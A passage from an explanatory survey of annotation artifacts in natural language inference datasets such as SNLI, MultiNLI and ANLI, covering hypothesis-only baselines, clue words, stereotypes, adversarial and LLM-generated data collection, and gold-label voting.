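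The two datasets with hypotheses written to order showed the largest gains relative to always guessing the most common label. However, Poliak and colleagues saw no obvious trend across all ten datasets, and two of the automatically built ones also contained clues to the label. In FN+, replacing a word often produced an ungrammatical sentence, which was a sign that the hypothesis did not follow. In a sample of hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

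SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these without a premise. The network beat the dataset's best published result of 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues thought using this kind of background knowledge was more defensible than using an accident of wording, but a model that does so still isn't using the premise.

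Size also complicates the comparison. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs and SICK has only 4,500, so a classifier is far less likely to find a pattern in SICK.

### Writing habits behind the clues

To find the words that gave labels away, Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For a word *w* and a label *y*,

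PMI(*w*, *y*) = log [*p*(*w*, *y*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*y*))] = log [*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if a word has no connection with the label and positive if the two occur together more often than chance predicts. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses, 88% of them in contradictions. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so "sleeping" occurs in them 0.88 / 0.333 = 2.64 times as often as chance predicts. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, 1.40, which is close to the maximum of log₂ 3 = 1.58 for a word that occurs with only one label.

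A rare word can reach that maximum by chance. "Opposing" occurred only five times in the same count, always in entailments. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The share of entailments for such a word would then be 105 / 305, or 34%, and its PMI would be almost zero. Only words that occur many times, and mostly with one label, stay near the top of the list.

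In entailments, those words were often general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". A worker can write a definitely true caption by calling a dog an animal, a guitar an instrument or a beach the outdoors. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and "woman" or "man" with "person". One worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" from a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

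For the neutral caption, the worker wrote that the woman was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". A photo seldom shows purposes or causes, so they suit the neutral label, and "because" became a clue to that label. Adjectives also became clues. Poliak and colleagues found that 93% of the hypotheses containing "tall" were neutral.

The contradiction for the same caption says that the woman is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Negative words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" are strong signs of contradiction, but many workers wrote contradictions without them. Most captions describe people doing something, and people can do very little while asleep, so a hypothesis that says they are sleeping contradicts nearly every caption. The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because the collection contains many photos of dogs.

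The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer because they add details. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

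The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The sample answers for the caption about two running dogs include two of the strongest entailment clues ("animals" and "outdoors"), a purpose ("to catch a stick") and an activity incompatible with running ("sitting on a couch"). Gururangan and colleagues thought the examples probably primed the workers, but nobody tested this by giving other workers different examples. Negation also signals contradiction in MultiNLI, whose prompts used other sentences.

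Even careful writers can produce some of these clues. Potts points out that negation is the best way to contradict someone relevantly, and that general claims are naturally more likely than specific ones to follow from a premise. He still counts negation as an artifact, because someone could build a dataset in which negated hypotheses mostly had labels other than contradiction, and human readers would have no trouble with it. For example, "Nobody is sleeping" follows from "Everyone is dancing".

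### Stereotypes in invented details

Workers who had to invent details about strangers also drew on stereotypes. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) measured pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis to see what workers added when a caption mentioned a particular kind of person. "Woman" in a premise was associated with "hairdresser" in the hypothesis. Among neutral pairs, "women" was associated with "gossip" and "husbands", and "men" with "engineers". All of these associations were statistically significant after correction for the number of word pairs tested.

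Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in neutral pairs. Rudinger and colleagues suggested that asking for something that "might be true" encourages stereotyped answers because it gives workers so much freedom. For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as the neutral hypothesis. The label is formally correct, because the caption does not settle whether the statement is true. But a program that treats neutral statements as equally likely to be true or false would greatly overestimate the chance that this one is true.

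The links for race and nationality looked weaker, possibly because fewer captions mention race or nationality. Rudinger and colleagues chose which words to look up and printed the lists that showed harmful stereotypes, so their results show that such patterns exist but not how common they are. A hypothesis-only classifier would miss many of these patterns, because they link a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis.

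### Easy and hard pairs

If a third of the labels are hard to guess from the hypothesis, the obvious next step is to see how ordinary models do on those pairs. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair *easy* if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and *hard* otherwise. They then tested three of the best networks of the time, which had trained on complete pairs:

| Network | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
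|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI figures are for the genres in the training data. Every network did at least 20 points worse on the hard pairs. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes to make a similar split, and two simpler networks dropped by 25 and 30 points. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and that the field had overestimated its progress.

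The drop fits that conclusion but may have other causes. The hard pairs are the ones fastText got wrong, so they probably include more than their share of ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, which any system would find difficult. Human accuracy on the hard pairs would help to separate these causes, but Gururangan and colleagues did not report it. A network that used only the same clues as fastText would have got every hard pair wrong. These networks got about 70% of SNLI's hard pairs right, so they must have used something else as well.

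Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels. They would also lose useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues stressed that artifacts don't make any single example wrong. The problem is the mix of examples, so they preferred to balance the clues across the labels.

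### Why the gap is not the share of reasoning

Suppose a model scores 90% with complete pairs and a hypothesis-only baseline scores 67%. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and conclude that the model reasons its way to the answer on 23% of the pairs. The two scores don't support this, because they leave open how far the correct answers overlap:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
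| Full model right | 57–67% | 23–33% |
| Full model wrong | 0–10% | 0–10% |

The full model's errors, 10% of the pairs, could all be on pairs that the baseline gets right, or all on pairs that it gets wrong. So the share that only the full model gets right can be anything from 23% to 33%. On SNLI, DIIN was right and fastText wrong on about 24% of the pairs, while fastText was right and DIIN wrong on about 4%. The difference between these shares matches the 19.5-point gap between the models' scores.

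Knowing which pairs both models label correctly would not show how the full model reached its answers. Where both are right, the full model may have used the give-away word, compared the two sentences, or done both. A person who reads "The man is sleeping" after a caption about a man inspecting a uniform can label the pair correctly by understanding it, even though "sleeping" alone would allow a good guess. Where only the full model is right, it may have reasoned, made a lucky guess or used a shortcut that involves the premise. The full model could therefore have reasoned on all of the 90% of pairs it labelled correctly, or on almost none of them, and the two scores would be the same.

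Some of the baseline's 67% accuracy comes from lucky guesses, so it does not show that 67% of the hypotheses give away their labels. If a share *k* of the hypotheses contained a perfect clue and the baseline guessed at random among the three labels on the rest, its accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, which equals 67% when *k* is about one half. This estimate is rough because real clues are seldom perfect.

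The baseline's score also depends on the classifier. On SNLI it rose from 63.3% with Naive Bayes to 67.0% with fastText and 69.0% with Poliak and colleagues' network, and later studies with larger pretrained models reached 70% to 72%. With a baseline of 72%, the gap in the example shrinks from 23 points to 18, although the full model is unchanged. Each score is only a lower bound on how accurately labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, because a better classifier may score higher.

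The gap also varies with the test set. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to be difficult for a model, using its responses as they worked. A RoBERTa network trained on this data scored 43.3% on the second round of test pairs, and a hypothesis-only version scored 42.6%. On MultiNLI, the same two networks scored 86.3% and 51.9%. A natural reading is that the full network used the premise in both datasets, but that what it had learned rarely helped on the difficult pairs. Subtracting one score from the other would instead suggest, less plausibly, that it reasoned on fewer than 1% of the pairs in the first dataset and on 34% in the second.

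### Clues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only baseline at chance level would not prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with an artificial dataset in which each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis one of B, D and F. The combination determines the label:

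| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. If the dataset consists only of these nine combinations, a classifier that sees only one sentence of each pair can label at most a third of the pairs correctly, while one that sees both sentences can score 100% by memorising the table, without understanding either sentence.

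Feng and colleagues gave a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language network, only the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise from SNLI pairs. Accuracy was 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the noun added, and 88.3% with complete pairs. The 4.5-point gain from adding the noun equals 15% of the hypothesis-only version's errors.

One of the new successes was "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera", which the classifier correctly labelled a contradiction. The full premise describes a boy smiling at the camera. Similar training captions had children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying children, so the classifier could associate the combination with contradiction. Feng and colleagues regarded the noun as useless to a human reader and the pattern as an artifact. That seems right for "camera" but may not hold for every noun. A last noun of "pool"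 would be evidence for a hypothesis about swimming, so some of the 15% may reflect partial information about the scene.

Tests with hypothesis-only models in 2018 found no clues to the labels in SICK, although researchers had known since 2014 that negative words identified most of its contradictions. Programs can also use the number of words the two sentences share as a shortcut, which researchers later studied with specially constructed pairs.

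### Do trained models use the premise?

The baseline is a separate classifier, so its success shows what clues a dataset contains, but not whether or how a model trained on complete pairs uses them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compared the two models to people learning a task from examples that allow cheating. A person who sees the complete examples may still learn the task properly, even if a person who sees only the clues has to cheat.

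They tested the idea by editing premises. Starting from pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, they rewrote the premise so that the label changed and left the hypothesis alone. In one pair, a little girl walks an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert is a contradiction. In the edited premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is an entailment. One of the researchers edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label, and the other checked them without seeing the labels. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI gave these shares of correct answers:

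| Original label | New label entailment | New label neutral | New label contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average was 73%, while the word-counting model got only 16% of the edited pairs right. On another 300 pairs from a related task, the RoBERTa model for that task scored about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that, despite the artifacts, the models had learned to use the premise in many cases but not all. They proposed treating a strong baseline as a warning that models *might* be ignoring the premise.

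The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its table supports. The same model scored 91% on the ordinary test set, about 18 points higher than when the wording no longer pointed to the right label. Its lowest accuracy, 42%, was on hypotheses that workers had written to be neutral but that now followed from the premise. These presumably still contained the added purposes and adjectives typical of neutral hypotheses. The figures are rough, with only 50 pairs per cell, but this one is far below the rest.

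Another way to test a trained model is to blank out the premise. When Tsuchiya replaced every premise word with a symbol for an unknown word, one network's accuracy on SNLI fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and another's from 81.4% to 48.6%. Both networks had evidently used the premise but could still beat chance without it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) objects to testing a model on half the input it was trained on, because the unfamiliar input alone may make it behave strangely.

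Elazar and colleagues replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen pair. For example, "You can find more information from the senior executive's plan" might now follow a sentence about the ancient settlement of the Ligurian coast. The new pair should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI did so between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time. Models trained on RTE, where a hypothesis-only baseline beats always guessing the most common label by only about 10 points, did so at least 97% of the time.

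These results are closer to Srikanth and Rudinger's than the papers' differing conclusions suggest. The base-sized version of RoBERTa, which Srikanth and Rudinger also used, changed its answer on 73.4% of the MultiNLI pairs. The tests differ in their data and in what counts as success, but both suggest that the model usually responds to the premise and quite often fails to. Elazar and colleagues also found that a strong baseline is a poor predictor of how models trained on complete examples behave. In some reading comprehension datasets, classifiers did well without the full input, yet models trained on the complete examples changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

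They had to leave SNLI out because of the coreference assumption. When they paired hypotheses with random captions and checked 50 of the pairs, only 70% were neutral. A caption and a hypothesis that both mention "a man" seem to describe the same man, so a hypothesis about a man hiking contradicts a caption about a man at a chalkboard.

Accuracy on MultiNLI did not reveal how often a model's answers depended on the premise. Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large after adding randomly matched sentence pairs, labelled "neutral", to the training data. Its accuracy was 89.3% both before and after, but the share of answers that changed when the premise was replaced with a random one rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. The retrained model may not understand the premise any better. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test just by detecting that two sentences have few words in common.

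### Leakage in later datasets

Models can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone in datasets released after 2018. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned pretrained language models on single sentences from ten datasets. Hypothesis-only accuracy was 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MultiNLI. It reached 61.5% on OCNLI, a Chinese dataset, where always guessing the most common label would give 36.8%. On SICK, the larger model scored four points higher than always guessing the most common label would, so even those hypotheses contain a weak clue to the label that the 2018 classifiers missed.

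Models can still use the clues in hypotheses after translation. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual model on English hypotheses from MultiNLI and tested it on human translations into 14 other languages. It scored 55.0%, where chance is 33.3%. They inferred that the clues lie partly in what workers chose to say, and not only in the particular English words. Some carryover is to be expected, since other languages also have words for "nobody" and "never", and a good translator will use them.

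In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the clues to the label were in the premises, and a model shown only those reached 63.5% accuracy. Saxon and colleagues therefore argued for testing whichever sentence people had written or selected with the label in mind. The best dataset in their comparison was one in which people had edited existing examples to change the labels. A model scored 39.0% on it from the hypotheses alone and 41.9% from the premises alone, about five and eight points above always guessing the most common label. Other researchers had generated a version of SNLI by machine to remove such clues, but a model shown only its hypotheses still scored 65.3%.

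## Experiments that change how examples are written

SNLI and SICK had different writers, instructions and sizes, so comparing the finished datasets cannot show which part of the procedure produced the clues. A controlled experiment changes one part, keeps the rest the same, and compares the results. Researchers usually measure how well a hypothesis-only model does on the new data and how well a model trained on the complete pairs does on other tests.

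### Five ways to ask for a hypothesis

Bowman and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2020 with 19 professional annotators, about ten of whom worked on each version of the task. Each version produced 8,500 training pairs with premises from Wikipedia. The baseline followed MultiNLI and gave annotators an empty box for each label. The last column of the table gives the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, for a RoBERTa network that trained first on the NLI pairs and then on each task. Without training on the NLI pairs, the network scored 67.3.

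| Version | What the writer does | Hypothesis only | Complete pairs | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | writes three sentences from scratch | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | does the same for a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit premise | edits three copies of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edit other | edits three copies of a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |
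| Contrast | writes sentences that are true, or false, of the premise but not of a similar sentence | 56.9% | 91.6% | 69.2 |

The contrast version had no neutral pairs, so guessing would get about half of its pairs right, and its accuracies are not comparable with the others.

Editing the premise had the largest effect. One annotator created a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote" in a sentence about a standpoint on Deaf people's right to collective space. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. In the edited data, neither "no" nor "never" was among the four words most closely tied to a label. Accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell by 17.5 points, while accuracy on complete pairs fell by only 1.9, so careless labelling cannot explain much of the larger drop.

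Many of the same people wrote for several versions, so this is good evidence that the request itself produces some of the clues. But the writers may also have improved with practice, since the versions ran one after another and the researchers regularly gave them feedback that discouraged repetitive patterns.

Reducing the clues did not improve the training data. Networks trained on data from any of the four alternatives scored lower on SuperGLUE than those trained on the baseline data, though the gaps were smaller for XLNet, the second network tested. Bowman and colleagues concluded that open-ended writing encourages a useful kind of creativity and that the clues are "a tolerable side-effect". They still thought the alternatives might suit test data, where clues do more harm.

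### Sentences that nobody wrote to order

Vania and colleagues had crowdworkers label sentence pairs but not write them. In one method, a program paired similar sentences from news text or Wikipedia. In the other, they took English Wikipedia sentences that an earlier project had matched with sentences in five other languages, and a program translated the foreign sentences into English. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so they got about twice as many pairs as they did with writing for the same budget, which was $1,791 for each news dataset and $1,445 for each Wikipedia one.

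| Source of the hypotheses | Training pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Complete pairs, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 2,734 | 47.8% | 38.1% | 56.6% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 2,740 | 32.1% | 35.5% | 53.6% |
| Similar sentences, news | 6,627 | 38.8% | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 6,174 | 44.6% | 45.0% | 53.8% |
| Translations, Wikipedia | 6,189 | 32.4% | 40.5% | 48.7% |

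A model that saw only the hypotheses could predict the labels only for the written news hypotheses. But it also failed on the written Wikipedia hypotheses, which presumably contain the usual clues, so these training sets may be too small for the test. Automatic pairing also strengthened a different clue, word overlap. Among the similar news sentences, entailed pairs had 47% of their distinct words in common, compared with about 22% for the other two labels. For written news hypotheses, the figures were 24% and 18%. A model can detect this overlap only if it sees both sentences.

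Vania and colleagues called their results clearly negative and recommended that future projects start from written hypotheses. When they used each dataset to prepare RoBERTa for five other language tasks, the automatic pairs lowered its average score by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while the written ones changed it by half a point at most. These losses are weaker evidence against automatic pairing than they seem. A single small task about pronouns accounted for most of the 5.3-point loss, and a BERT network gained slightly from every dataset, including the automatic ones. Labellers also agreed less about the automatic pairs, so noisy labels may have caused some of the loss.

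### Linguists who revise the instructions

Another option is to keep the writers and correct their habits as they appear. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided crowdworkers into three groups and had them write hypotheses for lines from *Slate* magazine. The 37 workers in the baseline group received no advice. For the second group, of 30, linguists examined each week's sentences and updated the instructions. The third group, of 32, could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. Each group wrote about 3,500 pairs a week for five weeks, and other workers checked 500 of them.

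The linguists banned words that had become clues to the label, such as "some" in entailments, "many" in neutral sentences and "never" in contradictions. They also offered workers a small bonus for meeting optional challenges, such as reusing none of the premise's content words. One worker met that challenge for the premise "and she doesn't floss while driving" by writing the neutral hypothesis "The woman has an automated car".

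Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data accumulated, but less in the two groups that linguists advised. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Models trained on complete pairs scored about five points lower on the advised groups' test data than on the baseline group's, so the advised groups' examples were harder. However, training on them did not improve accuracy on other MultiNLI genres or on adversarially written pairs. The chatroom had no measurable effect.

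Some of the extra difficulty may come from less obvious labels, since checkers confirmed the writer's label for about 90% of pairs in the second group and 94% in the baseline. The intervention was also fairly mild. Workers attempted the optional challenge in only 29% of cases in the second group and 21% in the third, and more than half said they would have done more for better pay. Even so, each pair cost 31% more than in the baseline, or 59% more with the chatroom, counting the linguists' time.

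### Writing to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI*, whose dataset is known as ANLI, relied on an opponent instead of an adviser. Workers still wrote to fit a label, as in SNLI, but tried to make a model answer wrongly:

1. The worker reads a short passage, usually from Wikipedia, and writes a hypothesis for the given label.
2. A model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it assigns to each label.
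3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed.
4. Two other people check each pair that fooled the model, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard pairs on which the writer and the checkers cannot agree.
5. The development and test sets take only checked pairs that fooled the model. The training set also includes failed attempts. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data, and the next round begins.

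In one passage, a Mexican journalist is assassinated, and the worker wrote the hypothesis that another individual "laid waste to" him. The label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral, and the worker guessed that the model had not learned the phrase.

In the first round, workers tried to fool a BERT network trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second and third rounds used groups of RoBERTa networks with progressively more training data, and the third also added passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides. The share of hypotheses that caused a confirmed model error was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third.

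A hypothesis-only RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three test sets, where chance is 33%, so the clues it had learned from those datasets were evidently useless on ANLI. When its training data included ANLI, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Trying to fool a model only discourages writers from leaving clues that the model has already learned to use, so they can still fall into new habits that it does not yet exploit.

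To find out what fooled the models, Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, classified all 3,200 development pairs by the kinds of inference a person needs to reach the label. One linguist spent several hundred hours on this. A second expert classified 300 of the pairs again, and the two agreed on 72% of decisions about the broad categories, where chance is 50%. A pair can belong to several categories:

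| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic, such as negation, comparison, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference, names and family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky, such as wordplay, word order and implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

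Williams and colleagues suggest that workers found that numbers fooled the first model, then moved on to something else once later models had improved by training on those examples. The figures fit this account only loosely. Between the first two rounds, which both used Wikipedia, the share of number problems fell by just 2.3 points. The large fall came in the third round, when the passages changed as well.

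More than half the pairs in every round require outside facts or a judgement of plausibility, and some of those facts go out of date. One passage describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment because this was true in 2019, when the worker wrote it. A reader who is marked wrong in a later year may have calculated the films' ages correctly.

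### A test shaped by its opponent

ANLI's test sets depend on the weaknesses of the particular models that writers were trying to fool. The first test set contains only examples that one BERT network got wrong, so that network scored 0% on it. A RoBERTa network with the same NLI training data scored 47.6%. The gap reflects the choice of which model to fool as well as any difference in ability. If writers had tried to fool RoBERTa instead, BERT would have had the advantage.

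Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem with a filter that deletes test pairs a chosen model finds easy. They applied it to MultiNLI, using each of 18 models as the filter. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test data, but with the strongest one as the filter, none exceeded 45%. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter was built from the same pretrained network as it was. Annotators had also disagreed on an unusually high share of the surviving pairs. Such disagreement should be less of a problem in ANLI, whose checkers removed many disputed pairs, but Phang and colleagues found signs that ANLI, too, was disproportionately hard for the models its writers had tried to fool.

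*Adversarial NLI* proposes collecting another round of examples if models master the test. *Dynabench* (2021) put this into practice with an online platform that started from ANLI's three rounds. New rounds keep the test difficult but change its contents, so a model's score on one round is not directly comparable with another model's score on the next.

The method has a better defence as a source of training data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared three separate groups of crowdworkers, who wrote hypotheses for the same ten paragraphs over 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, one wrote against a fixed model, and one wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, each labelled as entailed or not entailed. The test set contained about 1,000 hypotheses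 that researchers had written without any model's responses to guide them.

After the first four rounds, ordinary writing gave the best results. By the twentieth, a model trained on sentences written against the updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary sentences, which were less varied and contained more artifacts. For these ten paragraphs, the result answers the worry that adversarial data only prepares a model for more adversarial data. The experiment does not establish that the benefit extends to unfamiliar texts, because all the test hypotheses concerned the same paragraphs as the training data. The results may also explain why ANLI's three rounds, spread over thousands of passages, are a poor guide to what a longer effort would achieve.

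### Language models as writers

Language models can now write the examples. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 imitate difficult MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which a model's confidence had fluctuated during training, and grouped each with four others that seemed to need similar reasoning. Given one of these groups, GPT-3 wrote new pairs in the same pattern. For example, from a MultiNLI pair about a 5 percent chance that a part has no defects, it produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". A program kept the half of the new pairs that looked most difficult for the model, and two crowdworkers then labelled each one and could revise it.

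On the resulting 107,885 pairs, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. RoBERTa trained on WANLI was more accurate on all eight outside test sets than RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. On ANLI, for example, it scored 41.1%, compared with 32.4%. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one produced both fewer clues and better transfer, but Liu and colleagues changed the writer, the choice of examples and the filtering together and could not afford to test each change separately.

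WANLI also contains clues to the label, since a classifier that sees only the premise scores 42.9%. It could not score that high on MultiNLI, where every premise appears with all three labels. GPT-3 was also bad at writing contradictions, which make up only about 15% of the data. Annotators deliberately revised only 3.5% of the pairs, because those who revised freely in pilot studies often reintroduced well-known artifacts.

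*A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) used a language model to generate pairs across many subjects, balanced for length and label. Models trained on these pairs performed better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The results were very different when language models received the original instructions. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the text that SNLI's workers had read, with small changes to the output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. The researchers then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone and tested each on every writer's sentences:

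| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Examples written by all three models gave away their labels more often than examples written by people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. The researchers also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's.

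### Instruction, copying or habit

The models also left the same kinds of clue as human writers. They used general words such as "person" for entailments, added purposes and friendships for neutral hypotheses, and contradicted captions with negations or incompatible activities. This suggests that the instruction itself, which any sentence that fits the label satisfies, encourages both people and models to use wording that gives the label away.

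SNLI may have been in the models' training data. To test whether the models were just repeating it, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, compared each generated hypothesis with the human one for the same caption and label. On average, only about a fifth of the distinct words in the two sentences appeared in both. They also read thousands of examples and found that the models had seldom paraphrased SNLI. This rules out wholesale copying of sentences, but a model could have learned SNLI's general strategies without remembering its wording. They had hoped to check this with models whose training data is public, but those models wrote too many faulty entailments to be useful.

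Copying from the prompt explains some of the clues. "There" signals entailment in GPT-4's sentences, and "sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction in Mistral's. All three words occur in the prompt's sample captions about the two dogs. But GPT-4's most frequent clues to contradiction are "swimming" and "pool", and "pool" does not occur in those captions.

Annotators may also have used negation to save effort. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) attributes the negations in SNLI to how easy it is to turn "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". A language model does not tire and is not paid by the sentence, yet 94% of Mistral's hypotheses containing "not" were contradictions. However, Mistral learned from text by people who take such shortcuts, and Proebsting and Poliak found that the generated data repeated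 some of SNLI's gender stereotypes.

None of this explains why the scores for the generated datasets were so much higher than the 72% for SNLI. The most likely reason is that about 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while each generated dataset came from a single model, which tends to repeat its most probable answer. The instruction may explain what type of clue appears, and the use of a single model may explain why it appears so often.

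The best evidence that the instruction is responsible still comes from the annotators who edited premises, because the request changed while the pool of writers stayed the same. WANLI also supports this explanation, since GPT-3 left weaker clues when it imitated varied examples. But GPT-3 is a different model from the three that followed SNLI's instructions, and people and programs screened its examples. A cleaner test would give GPT-4 both the original instruction and the editing task, with the same captions.

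Low hypothesis-only scores for newer datasets can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21% to 29% for two language models shown only the hypotheses, compared with 77% to 88% for complete pairs. It takes the low scores, which are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, as evidence that the data is robust against simple artifacts. But these are F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. If the three labels are equally common and the score is an average over them, a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would get 50% for that label and zero for the other two, or about 17% overall, even if the hypotheses contained many clues to the correct labels. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as researchers did for SNLI, would be a stronger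 test.

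## Many people labelling the same pair

Researchers score models against gold labels. In SNLI and MultiNLI, each test pair's gold label comes from five votes. Five votes are enough when nearly everyone reads the pair the same way, but when readers are divided, the gold label depends partly on who happened to vote.

Suppose that 60% of all possible readers would call a pair neutral, 30% an entailment and 10% a contradiction. If five of them vote at random, the chance that neutral gets at least three votes is

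10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

The same calculation gives entailment a majority 16% of the time and contradiction 1%. In the remaining 15%, no label reaches three votes, so the pair has no gold label and is left out of the test. A system that always names the label most people would choose therefore scores 0.68 / 0.85, or about 80%, on such pairs when they have a gold label, and is marked wrong on the other 20%.

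The calculation simplifies SNLI, where the first vote is the label the author was writing for. With the same readers casting the other four votes, the results are:

| First vote | Neutral wins | Entailment wins | Contradiction wins | No gold label | Score of a system that answers "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random reader's | 68% | 16% | 1% | 15% | 80% |
| author, writing for neutral | 82% | 8% | under 1% | 9% | 90% |
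| author, writing for entailment | 48% | 35% | under 1% | 17% | 57% |
| author, writing for contradiction | 48% | 8% | 5% | 39% | 78% |

### A hundred votes instead of five

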